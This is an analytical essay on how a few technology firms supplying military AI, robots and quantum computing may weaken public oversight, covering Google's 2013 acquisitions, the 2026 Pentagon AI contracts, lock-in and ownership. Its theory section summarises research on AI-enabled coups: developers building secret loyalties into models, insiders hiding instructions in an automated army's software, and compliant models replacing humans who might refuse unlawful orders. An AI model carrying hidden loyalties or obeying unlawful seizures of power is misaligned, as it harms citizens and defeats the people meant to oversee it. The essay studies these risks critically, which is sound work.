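# Concentration of power in large technology firms that develop military robotics and quantum computing, and the risks to public oversight

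## What the worry is and where it came from

A small number of technology firms build the artificial intelligence (AI) models, cloud services, robots and quantum computers that armed forces and intelligence agencies use or hope to use. Critics worry that governments are coming to depend on these firms, and that legislatures, courts and citizens can no longer follow what governments or the firms do with the technology. Defenders answer that armed forces have always bought from private industry, and that a country that turned away the best suppliers would fall behind its rivals.

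An early version of the worry dates from 2013, when Google gained access to a quantum computer and bought eight robot makers.

### Google in 2013

The quantum computer came first. On 16 May, Neven (2013) announced on Google's behalf, in *Launching the Quantum Artificial Intelligence Lab*, a laboratory at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to study whether quantum computing could advance machine learning. It would house a machine from the Canadian firm D-Wave Systems, and the non-profit Universities Space Research Association would invite outside researchers to share time on it. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a mixture of 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary bit holds one or the other. Neven hoped this would help with optimisation, the search for the best among a huge number of possible answers, which he pictured as a landscape of hills and valleys. An ordinary program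 walks downhill and often gets stuck in a valley that is not the lowest, while a quantum machine may tunnel through the ridge to a deeper one. D-Wave had previously sold only one machine, to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin in 2011, according to Scientific American's *Google and NASA Snap Up Quantum Computer D-Wave Two*.

Google bought eight robotics companies in the second half of the year. NDTV listed them in December: Schaft, Industrial Perception, Meka, Redwood Robotics, Bot & Dolly, Autofuss, Holomni and Boston Dynamics. Google put them into a new division under Andy Rubin, who had run Android, its phone software. Boston Dynamics drew nearly all the attention. Marc Raibert, a former professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded it in 1992, and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) had largely funded it. Search Engine Journal used the federal spending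 database to put its Pentagon contracts since 2000 at nearly $140 million. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had paid for BigDog, a four-legged robot meant to carry soldiers' loads over rough ground, and was paying for humanoid robots under a $10.8 million contract. That December, Schaft won a DARPA contest for disaster-response robots, and the runner-up used a Boston Dynamics robot.

The combination alarmed people. Google already ran the dominant search engine, its phone software was on more than a billion devices, and it had recently hired Geoffrey Hinton, a leading neural network researcher, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In WNYC Studios' *Google's Robot Brigade*, a radio interview from the weeks after the purchases, the presenter Brooke Gladstone described "nervous speculation" about what Google might do with a robot army, and quoted a scientist's remark that robotics "turns data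 into physical action automatically". The fear was that a company that knew what people searched for and where they went would also own machines that could act on that knowledge, and perhaps one day a computer that could read other people's encrypted data.

The worry was greater because Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had begun leaking the agency's files that summer. BuzzFeed News' *Google Joins The Military-Industrial Complex* noted that Google kept turning up in them. In January 2014, PBS NewsHour's *NSA aims to build quantum computer that could crack world's encryptions*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the files also showed the NSA was spending nearly $80 million on research towards "a cryptologically useful" quantum computer. Cartwright (2014), in *NSA keys into quantum computing*, described that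 programme as classified. Google had announced its own quantum laboratory on a company blog, so the secrecy in quantum computing lay more with the state than with the firm.

The D-Wave machine posed no threat to encryption. It had 512 qubits, but it could only tackle optimisation problems and was not a universal computer that can run any program. Its speed was also in doubt. An expert hired by D-Wave found it 3,600 times faster than a leading conventional computer on the one type of problem it was built for. But Daniel Lidar, who directed the centre housing Lockheed's machine, told Nature that ordinary computers were still faster on every problem his group had tested.

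The robots also had a commercial explanation. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, told WNYC that Google wanted to compete with Amazon in selling and delivering goods, automate manufacturing, and map places that cars cannot reach. His account also included tracking people through their Android phones to show them better advertisements. Google disclosed no price or plan, and told reporters only that it would honour the existing military contracts and did not intend to become a military contractor on its own.

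That last assurance troubled the other side. Army Technology's *Boston Dynamics Big Dog robot* quoted Missy Cummings, a former fighter pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and automation at MIT, on the danger that innovation would move to commercial products and leave the military "playing second fiddle". On this view, a rich company could take a key supplier away from the state with a single purchase.

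### What happened to the robots

The single all-powerful company did not emerge. Google's robotics group produced little and began to lose talent, according to IEEE Spectrum, and on 9 June 2017 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank (2017) announced that it would buy Boston Dynamics and Schaft from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Three and a half years later, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai agreed to buy about 80% of Boston Dynamics at a valuation of $1.1 billion, according to SoftBank's *Hyundai Motor Group to Acquire Controlling Interest in Boston Dynamics* (2020). Hyundai Motor Group (2021) completed the purchase on 21 June 2021, and in July 2026 it moved to buy SoftBank's remaining stake (Yang and Kim, *Hyundai Motor Group to own Boston Dynamics in full*).

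By then Boston Dynamics had turned to civilian customers. It began selling Spot, a robot the size of a large dog, in June 2020, and within a year hundreds were working in power utilities, construction, factories and mines. For this one firm, at least, Cummings had been closer to right than the people who feared a robot army. Google kept its quantum research and returned to the robots as a supplier in January 2026, when Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that its humanoid robot Atlas would use AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, and that the first customers would be car factories.

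### The question in 2026

A small American purchase shows how responsibility now spreads over several firms. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security planned to spend up to $2 million on Spot robots for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports migrants. Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal* reported that the resulting contract, for four robots, went to Radeco, a Connecticut firm that modifies Spot and sells it under another name. Boston Dynamics, a subsidiary of a Korean carmaker, makes Spot and provides technical support, and ICE will operate the robots. More than 300 of some 1,400 Boston Dynamics employees signed a petition against the deal.

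Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to turn its robots into weapons and requires US police and public safety users to publish a policy on how they use Spot. It can stop software updates or end a licence if a customer breaks the terms. But NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) reports that the company did not answer when reporters asked what it would do in such a case. The public disclosure rule therefore depends on whether a private seller is willing to enforce it against a government customer.

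The AI contracts reach much further. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) named eight companies: Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not among them. It had wanted contractual limits on surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that relying on a single company would have been irresponsible, which Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) read as an acknowledgement of that quarrel.

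Having eight suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, because it can replace a company that refuses its terms. This does not by itself improve public oversight, since eight companies working on a classified network are no easier for outsiders to watch than one. The question in 2026 therefore has two parts that can change independently: how much the state depends on a few firms, and how much of that relationship outsiders can see and correct.

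### What the three technologies give a state

Militaries now use AI models and cloud services. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can read, summarise and compare far more text, imagery and intercepted communication than any staff of analysts. The Pentagon's stated purposes, reported in Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks*, include helping personnel to "streamline data synthesis" and make decisions in complex operations. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute cited by Newsmax, AI can shorten the time needed to find and strike a target, and it helps to organise weapons maintenance and supply. The same ability lets governments carry out surveillance with far fewer people. Governments have long collected more information than they had people to examine, and that shortage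 protected many who were of no particular interest.

The models need data centres to run in, and the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply both, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. TechSpot also reported that US forces had used Claude during the Iran conflict and in the 2026 operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

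Military robots let a state apply force, or do dangerous work, with fewer people. By 2014, more than 3,500 PackBots, small tracked machines for bomb disposal, were in service around the world, many of them with US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. Around that time General Robert Cone, who headed the US Army's training command, spoke of cutting a brigade combat team from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 and filling the gap with robots and unmanned systems. Most military robots have a human operator. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and refers to a machine that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Legged robots like Spot are mostly used for inspection, so videos of them are poor evidence of the state of autonomous weapons.

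The military value of quantum computers still lies mostly in the future. Researchers expect them to simulate molecules and materials that ordinary computers can't. Intelligence agencies care more about codebreaking, because Shor's algorithm, known since the 1990s, would let a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer break the public-key encryption in common use. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine, but it could matter before it exists, because an agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has one.

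### Who watches, and what they need

Public oversight is the ability of legislatures, courts, auditors, the press and citizens to learn what the state and its suppliers do, judge it and have it changed. It requires all three, so it fails when everybody knows about an abuse but nobody can stop it, just as it fails when the abuse stays secret.

A legislature oversees agencies through money, law and the power to question officials. For this to work, it must know that a programme exists, its staff must understand the technology well enough to ask useful questions, and the agency must need to come back for more money. NHPR noted that Congress gave ICE more than three times its annual funding in the summer of 2026. An agency with that much money has less reason to satisfy a committee.

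Courts can order a government to stop only after somebody sues, and American courts generally require plaintiffs to show that they were harmed themselves. A person singled out by a classified system will rarely know it. Anthropic's grievance reached a judge quickly because a company that loses its contracts knows at once and can afford lawyers.

Auditors and inspectors depend on access to records. In the United States, they include the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the inspectors general inside each department. When a private supplier runs the system, some of those records are on the supplier's computers, and whether auditors can get them may depend on the contract. Inspectors also need protection from the officials they inspect.

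The press needs people willing to talk and laws that force the release of documents. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not companies, and agencies may withhold classified material and confidential business information. The law can still produce records. The news site The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's records on its dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described what came out. The military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline an instruction, a detail that Biddle (2026) covered separately in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. Readers learned this in September 2026, after the lawsuit. Insiders are not a reliable substitute for the law. In the spring, hundreds of Google employees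 asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because, they said, they would not know if someone used their product for harm.

### Concentration and the evidence for it

Concentration is a state of affairs in which few suppliers, or few people within them, control a capability that others need. Economists usually measure the part that concerns suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers in a market:

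HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the two smaller firms merge, it rises to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Squaring gives large firms extra weight because a buyer facing one large firm and several small ones has less choice than a buyer facing the same number of equal-sized firms.

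The index requires each company's market share, which outsiders cannot calculate for the Pentagon's eight AI suppliers because the Pentagon did not disclose what it pays each one. With equal shares they would score 1,250, which is fairly low. If one of them held 65% and the other seven 5% each, the score would be 4,400. The index also measures only one market at a time. Five equal model makers score 2,000, but if all five run their models in the same company's data centres, the data-centre market scores 10,000, and a failure or refusal by that company would stop all five. The index does not capture vendor lock-in either, which is dependence on one supplier because switching to another would take too much time or money, or sacrifice too much capability.

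Numbers like these are only one kind of evidence, and it helps to consider the kinds in rough order of how close they come to what governments actually do. Theory has to come first because without it we can't tell which facts matter. Ownership and spending records are the easiest to check, but a shareholding shows only who could give an order, not whether anyone did. Contracts add what the parties promised each other. Field reports describe what armies did with the products, but often rely on unnamed officials. Leaks reveal what governments meant to keep hidden, usually without the documents that would put it in context. In court, an opponent can challenge each claim, but only on the points in dispute. Audits and legislative records come last because they bear most directly on oversight. The overseers produce them, and they include the overseers' complaints about what they could not get.

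## Theory: how concentrated supply could weaken oversight, and the case against

A market can be highly concentrated and still be under good public control. When a government buys from a handful of suppliers, several other things must happen before its overseers lose control, and any of them may fail to happen. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which analyses a much larger danger, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) do not treat evidence for one step in a causal chain as evidence for the whole chain, and they decline to put a probability on the final outcome. The same caution applies here. Reasoning can show that a chain of events is possible and what traces it would leave, but only a count of cases can show how often it happens, and secrecy makes counting difficult.

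Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that concentration does not in itself violate anyone's rights, but becomes risky when people need a service, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how the provider makes decisions, and can't obtain an effective review. A government that buys military technology can end up in the same position, as can the citizens it answers to.

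### From arms makers to technology firms

The theories start from a change in who supplies armies. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024) described defence work spreading from the Washington area to California. The Pentagon still spent much of its budget on conventional weapons but increasingly wanted systems with AI in them, and large technology companies, venture capital and private equity firms were profiting. González, an anthropologist, worried about the cost of the resulting products and about start-ups that brought a "move fast and break things" approach to defence.

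In 2025 the Italian economists Dario Guarascio and Mario Pianta named the new arrangement the "digital-military-industrial complex", adapting the phrase President Eisenhower used in 1961 to warn about the arms industry's influence. *Big Tech and the US Digital-Military-Industrial Complex* (Coveri, Cozza and Guarascio, 2025) contrasts large technology firms with older contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which depended on public money and designed their products for the military. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn most of their profits from civilians and then adapt civilian products for the armed forces. The Pentagon is therefore a fairly small customer of companies it badly needs, which gives those companies more bargaining power than arms makers had.

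Coveri and colleagues call the relationship "mutual dependence" because the companies also want public contracts from the state, and its diplomatic help when foreign governments try to regulate them. They expect a state that depends more on these firms to be less willing to tax them, break them up or limit their access to personal data. Their contract figures and lists of job moves are good evidence that the two sides have grown closer. They are weaker evidence that this makes governments less willing to restrict the firms, since there is no record of why a government never imposed a restriction.

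### Lock-in

Vendor lock-in usually begins with a sensible purchase, often at a good price. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a critical report from a British think tank, mentions that Google gave the US government a temporary discount of 71% on some of its services. Staff then learn the system, programmers build other software on top of it, and security officials approve it for sensitive data. Each of these makes leaving more expensive. The effect on price is easy to work out:

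highest yearly price the present supplier can charge = rival's yearly price + (cost of switching ÷ years in the new contract)

Suppose a rival would charge an agency $100 million a year for five years, and switching would cost $150 million. The present supplier can charge up to $130 million a year before the agency would save money by leaving. Instead of charging the extra $30 million, it can impose an equivalent burden through poor service or slowness in handing over records that an auditor wants. In wartime, switching can also lead to failures while soldiers learn a new system, and the harm can far exceed the amount billed.

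Concentrated supply could weaken oversight at the last step, when an agency has to act on a reported fault. An inspector may report a serious fault and Congress may hold a hearing, but the agency can respond that it has no alternative supplier.

Two other processes can make this worse over time. Cloud companies sell their services as black boxes, as Common Wealth points out, so the Pentagon learns little about the technology by using it and becomes a less capable buyer. The number of alternative suppliers may also shrink. Marciniak describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more computing power.

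The theory would gain support if an agency recorded a serious failure, said it wanted to leave its supplier, and renewed the contract anyway, and would lose support if an agency changed supplier within a few months at little cost. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic offers some evidence for each side. It took the Pentagon about two months to announce agreements with eight other companies. But Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, noted reports that the military was still using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

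### Secrecy on top of secrecy

A government can classify what it does, such as which targets an army chose with the help of a program, while the company that made the program can keep its training methods and failure rate as trade secrets. Either kind of secrecy leaves gaps on its own. Journalists can question a company's other customers and try the product, and members of an intelligence committee can ask about a classified operation behind closed doors.

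A secret operation is harder to oversee when it relies on a proprietary product. Journalists don't know what to test the product on, and committee members hear about the operation from officials who may not know how the product works. Only a few officials and cleared company engineers understand both the operation and the product, and they are the people overseers are supposed to check.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has a related theory, which she discusses in *The Double Black Box*, a podcast episode named after her book (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025). The outer box is the ordinary secrecy of national security work. The inner box is the AI itself, because nobody can fully trace how a large model reaches an answer. Patel (2025), who reviewed the book, thought it amply proved that the two together make it hard to hold the executive branch to account. Because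 the inner box is not a trade secret, it would remain even if the company published everything it knew. Trade secrecy is a further layer on top of the two that Deeks describes, and the only one of the three that a contract could remove.

There is also a good argument that the move to commercial suppliers may have made military software easier to understand. Millions of civilians use commercial AI models and find their faults in public, while a traditional arms maker's targeting software has no outside users. *Tip of the Iceberg*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, points out that large technology companies also publish thousands of research papers a year. The size of any improvement depends on how closely the military version of a model resembles the public one. The Pentagon's request for a model that would seldom refuse an instruction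 suggests that the two can differ in important ways.

The experience of people who already have security clearance would settle whether commercial secrecy adds to official secrecy. It does if a cleared inspector cannot examine a system because the supplier holds the logs and need not release them. It adds very little if inspectors routinely get test results and logs and can publish their conclusions.

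### Contracts in place of laws

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls the American way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and judges it flexible but deeply inadequate. It develops unplanned when Congress leaves a question open, such as whether the military may use a language model to search data about Americans. An agency wants the model now, so its negotiators and the company's lawyers settle the question themselves, and other agencies copy the wording. By the time Congress takes an interest, the practice already has users and a budget. The people it affects had no say in the contract, usually can't read it, and generally can't sue to enforce it.

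According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Tillipman doubts that such contracts are suited to surveillance, autonomous weapons or intelligence work. Procurement exists to get the government a working product at a fair price, and its officials have no particular authority to decide how much surveillance a democracy should accept.

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has published a similar argument. Congress has set some reporting requirements for military AI, but no substantive rules on which uses the military may pursue. A company can't fill that gap by keeping its own restrictions, because the government will get an unrestricted model from another supplier. Only legislation lasts through a change of supplier or president. This argument makes company rules look weak, which undercuts the fear that companies are becoming lawmakers. But those rules may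 still make Congress feel it need not act, even if they are too weak to restrain the government when it matters.

Contracts can also protect people where the law does not. Anthropic asked for limits on autonomous weapons that no statute contained. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Daniel Castro of ITIF distinguished this request from the company's objection to domestic surveillance, where the Constitution and existing statutes already constrain the government. A contract clause on autonomous weapons may therefore be the only specific rule on the subject, while a clause on surveillance overlaps with public law, though perhaps not completely.

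If contracts are replacing laws, the answer to the same policy question should vary by supplier and change when the supplier changes, without any vote. It would count against the theory if Congress passed detailed rules and the contracts followed them.

### Fewer people needed

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed without any law or court stopping it.

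Even a dictator relies on supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could remove this check. If machines that follow every order take over the work of soldiers, police and officials, the dictator no longer needs those supporters. A regime could also keep the machines loyal by storing a copy of an obedient model and replacing its workforce with fresh copies whenever it liked.

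MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways to seize an automated army. Insiders could hide instructions in its software, or a foreign enemy could hack it. A sitting leader could turn it against the other branches of government, which political scientists call a self-coup. They also consider a company at the technological frontier that builds its own army. This last possibility is the most speculative part of the argument. It depends on their forecast of an "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots at great speed.

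*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the fullest treatment and describes three risks. Leaders could make AI workers loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Developers could build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that a system serves its official owner until a chosen moment. A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, for planning or cyberattack, while everybody else has only weaker ones. Concentration matters most for the last two. If one company's model runs in most of the armed forces, one hidden instruction reaches most of them, and very few employees need to know about it.

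Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that include rules forbidding AI systems to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group. A model that refused plainly unlawful orders would be harder to intimidate than a conscript, so AI could preserve the check that it threatens. The Pentagon's interest in low refusal rates is therefore relevant here. But a model that refuses too many legitimate requests is also a nuisance, and we can't infer from a low overall refusal rate how a model would respond to an illegal order.

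The theory does not yet describe robots, which mostly still need people to operate, repair and recharge them. People who can refuse may become scarce sooner in surveillance, where software already does much of the reading. Strong evidence for the theory would be a government using machines to complete an operation that its staff had refused to carry out, or an agency conducting surveillance on a scale that it could never have staffed. Evidence against it would be automated operations that still need many people's consent, or refusals that still stop operations.

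Refusal by a supplier's employees is a weaker check than refusal by soldiers. More than 3,000 Google workers signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the work in 2018. Coveri and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon soon took it over, so the programme continued.

### Influence over the overseers

The last route is through influence over the people responsible for oversight. Companies lobby legislators, donate money, and lend experts to official bodies. Officials who lack technical staff come to rely on those experts. Some officials later take jobs with the companies, and others may hope to. As a result, officials could question the companies less rigorously even if no one does anything corrupt.

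Contact between the large technology firms and government is well documented. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon sat on it. According to Common Wealth's summary, the commission's final report recommended more public money for AI research that companies and universities would mostly carry out. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, joined Amazon's board in 2020. Doug Beck moved from Apple to head the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, counted 258 moves between Google and federal agencies from 2006 to 2016.

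Hiring from suppliers also has an innocent explanation. A government that wants to buy cloud computing sensibly should hire people who understand it, and most of them have worked for the companies that sell it. To show influence, a researcher would have to find decisions that changed, such as a committee dropping a restriction after a company objected, with no better reason on the record. A government imposing costly rules on its own suppliers would be evidence against influence.

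The US government has acted against some large technology companies. A federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to Prime customers. But Common Wealth considers the remedies against Google lenient, and notes that President Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. This evidence gives some support to both sides, but it concerns search engines and shopping. A government might fight a company over those while asking it very little about its military work.

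### The case for large suppliers

ITIF defends the large companies mainly by arguing that only they can pay for certain kinds of research. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $227 billion on research and development in 2024, more than the US government's entire non-defence research budget. This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' contribution to research, because much corporate development goes into improving existing products. Still, the companies have sustained the long losses that ITIF lists. Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Microsoft has worked since 2005 on a type of quantum computer that may turn out to be impossible. Google had worked on quantum computing for 13 years by 2019, when its processor performed a calculation that Google said was beyond any conventional machine.

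Few start-ups could survive that, and government grants usually run for shorter periods. ITIF adds that China supports its industry with public money, including a $138 billion fund for quantum computing, AI and semiconductors. On this view, if the United States broke up its largest companies, the Pentagon would have more suppliers but worse technology.

Google's robotics group showed that money does not guarantee results, since Boston Dynamics found civilian customers only after Google had sold it. The need for scale also varies among the three technologies. Training a frontier AI model or building a quantum processor is extremely expensive, but a small firm can design a useful drone. ITIF makes a good case against breaking the companies up, but companies with large research budgets can still be audited, so its case does not settle most of the oversight question.

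Concentration may even make oversight easier. Inspectors need cleared staff who understand each supplier's system. Such people are scarce, and they can learn five systems better than fifty. If several AI models run in the same company's data centres, that company's logs are one place to look for misuse of all of them. A large company also has lawyers, compliance staff and a reputation to protect, whereas a small contractor may dissolve and its records may be lost. Radeco's resale of Spot robots to ICE under another name shows how small intermediaries can make responsibility harder to trace.

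This argument assumes that inspectors are allowed to look and can punish what they find. Otherwise, having few suppliers mostly helps officials keep an arrangement quiet. Even with these powers, I expect the argument to hold for technical faults but less well for misuse that the government itself has ordered.

Spreading capability also has dangers. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at attacking computer systems. The essay predicts that competitors and eventually freely downloadable models will catch up, and that a smaller group will then be enough to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment. The earlier worry about needing fewer people applies here too, except that the small group could be anywhere. Similarly, if codebreaking quantum computers had ten owners rather than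 one, ten could read other people's messages.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to frontier AI, but they also fear cheap drone swarms and engineered diseases. These positions are compatible if governments can share general abilities widely while restricting the most dangerous ones, though a single model may have both kinds of ability.

### When the state is the stronger party

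Many suppliers tend to depend on the government more than it depends on them, contrary to lock-in theory, which treats the government as a captive customer. A firm that makes something only armies want has one main buyer at home, a situation economists call monopsony, and that buyer can ruin it by no longer buying. The government also has powers that no ordinary customer has. Castro warned that labelling a company a supply chain risk would probably force other federal agencies to stop using its services as well, so a dispute over one contract could cost the company far more than the contract was worth. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) also mentions reported threats to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

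The government's leverage as a customer varies by company. Common Wealth put the value of Microsoft's active Pentagon contracts in the 2025 fiscal year at just over $1.5 billion. That is about 0.5% of Microsoft's 2024 revenue of $281.7 billion, or less if the contracts' value is spread over several years. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would do little harm to Microsoft, but much more to specialised defence firms such as Palantir and Anduril. The government's hold over the largest companies comes mainly from its other powers, such as those over exports, energy and antitrust.

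The American government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, and allowed Nvidia to sell certain AI chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department temporarily banned foreign use of some Anthropic models. Common Wealth also reports that Microsoft suspended the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to comply with an American executive order. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of action "weaponized interdependence", in which a state uses its own companies' worldwide networks to watch other people or cut them off. On this view, concentration is dangerous because a government has fewer companies to pressure. A president who wants data on millions of people needs the cooperation of only three cloud companies.

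Governments can also weaken oversight without help from their suppliers. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, criticises the strategy for treating security approvals, testing and contracting procedures as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. It argues that this turns safeguards into negotiable exceptions. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, found a similar tendency in Congress, where the 2025 defence policy bill would have cut back the cost data that contractors must disclose and some of the tests their products must pass.

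This complicates every test of the five mechanisms. If oversight of military AI gets worse while a few companies come to dominate the market, their dominance may be the cause, or officials in a hurry may have removed the checks for all suppliers. If the checks have also disappeared for equipment that many firms supply, concentration is probably not the main reason.

A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that, in a cynical world, a leader could cite the danger of a coup as a reason to put allies in charge of the AI laboratories. The reader did not endorse this prediction, but the objection is fair. Safeguards that depend on the president's appointees offer little protection against the president, so Congress, the courts and independent inspectors would each need some access of their own.

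## Ownership and spending records for AI and military robots

American law requires listed companies to name their large shareholders and state how many votes each one holds, and federal agencies publish most of their unclassified contracts. Private companies disclose much less, typically a valuation and the names of some investors when they raise money. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about Alphabet or Lockheed Martin, less about the drone maker Anduril, and very little about what intelligence agencies buy from any of them.

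### Who supplies what, and who owns the suppliers

The table covers the Pentagon's main suppliers of AI and autonomous machines, along with some makers of general-purpose robots that armed forces could adapt.

| Product | Firm | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI models | OpenAI | A non-profit foundation appoints the board; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| | Google | Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes |
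| | xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |
| | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Listed, with no controlling shareholder |
| | Reflection | Private; Nvidia is an investor |
| | Anthropic | Listed; a trust elects most of the board, and the founders control most other votes |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | As above; co-founder Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle |
| Military data software | Palantir | Listed; three founders hold just under half of the votes |
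| Drones and autonomous vehicles | Anduril | Private; founder Palmer Luckey and venture capital firms |
| | Shield AI, Saildrone, Applied Intuition | Private; mostly venture capital and private equity |
| | Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics, Boeing | Listed, with no controlling shareholder |
| Ground and humanoid robots | Boston Dynamics | Hyundai Motor Group |
| | Ghost Robotics | LIG Nex1, a South Korean missile maker, holds a majority |
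| | Tesla | Listed; Musk is the largest shareholder |
| | Agility Robotics, Apptronik, Figure | Private; venture capital and industrial investors |

Some owners have a stake in more than one supplier. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center, Toh and Ayoub (2026) trace Palantir and Anduril to some of the same people. Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir and chairs its board, and his investment firm Founders Fund was an early backer of Anduril. So was Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder. A few investors therefore profit whichever of the two companies wins a contract, which is missed when they are counted as independent suppliers.

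The Pentagon now also takes ownership stakes in private companies. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported that a Senate defence panel wanted limits on these investments, a board to oversee them and regular briefings. A department that owns part of a supplier gains when the supplier succeeds, so it has a reason to overlook faults in products it should be judging as a customer.

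### Who holds the votes

An investor's share of a company's profits can differ widely from their share of the votes. Suppose a company has issued 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each. The founders own about 9% of the company but cast half of the votes.

Alphabet has shares with one vote, shares with ten votes and shares with none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the ten-vote shares, so together they can outvote all other shareholders while owning a small minority of the company. A resolution asking Alphabet to report on its military work would fail if both men opposed it, even if pension funds and employees backed it.

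Musk controls SpaceX in a similar way, with most of the votes and less than half of the equity. SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, which is why some lists of the Pentagon's AI suppliers name SpaceX and others xAI. Toh and Ayoub call SpaceX arguably the most dominant of the newer defence technology firms because of its satellite contracts. Musk therefore has the final say over both a leading satellite supplier and a maker of frontier models. At Tesla, each share has one vote, so he needs the support of other investors.

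Anthropic chose a more complicated structure when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising tens of billions of dollars while giving public shareholders almost no say. According to its filing for the sale, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this control once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

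Concentrated voting power can help or harm the public, because founders whom nobody can outvote can turn down a profitable contract on principle or accept one that most shareholders would oppose. In both cases, a few people whom the public did not choose make a decision that affects it.

### Concentration among the model suppliers

The calculation below assumes equal shares because the Pentagon has not published what it pays each maker of AI models. With *n* equal firms, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 10,000 ÷ *n*, the lowest score possible for *n* suppliers.

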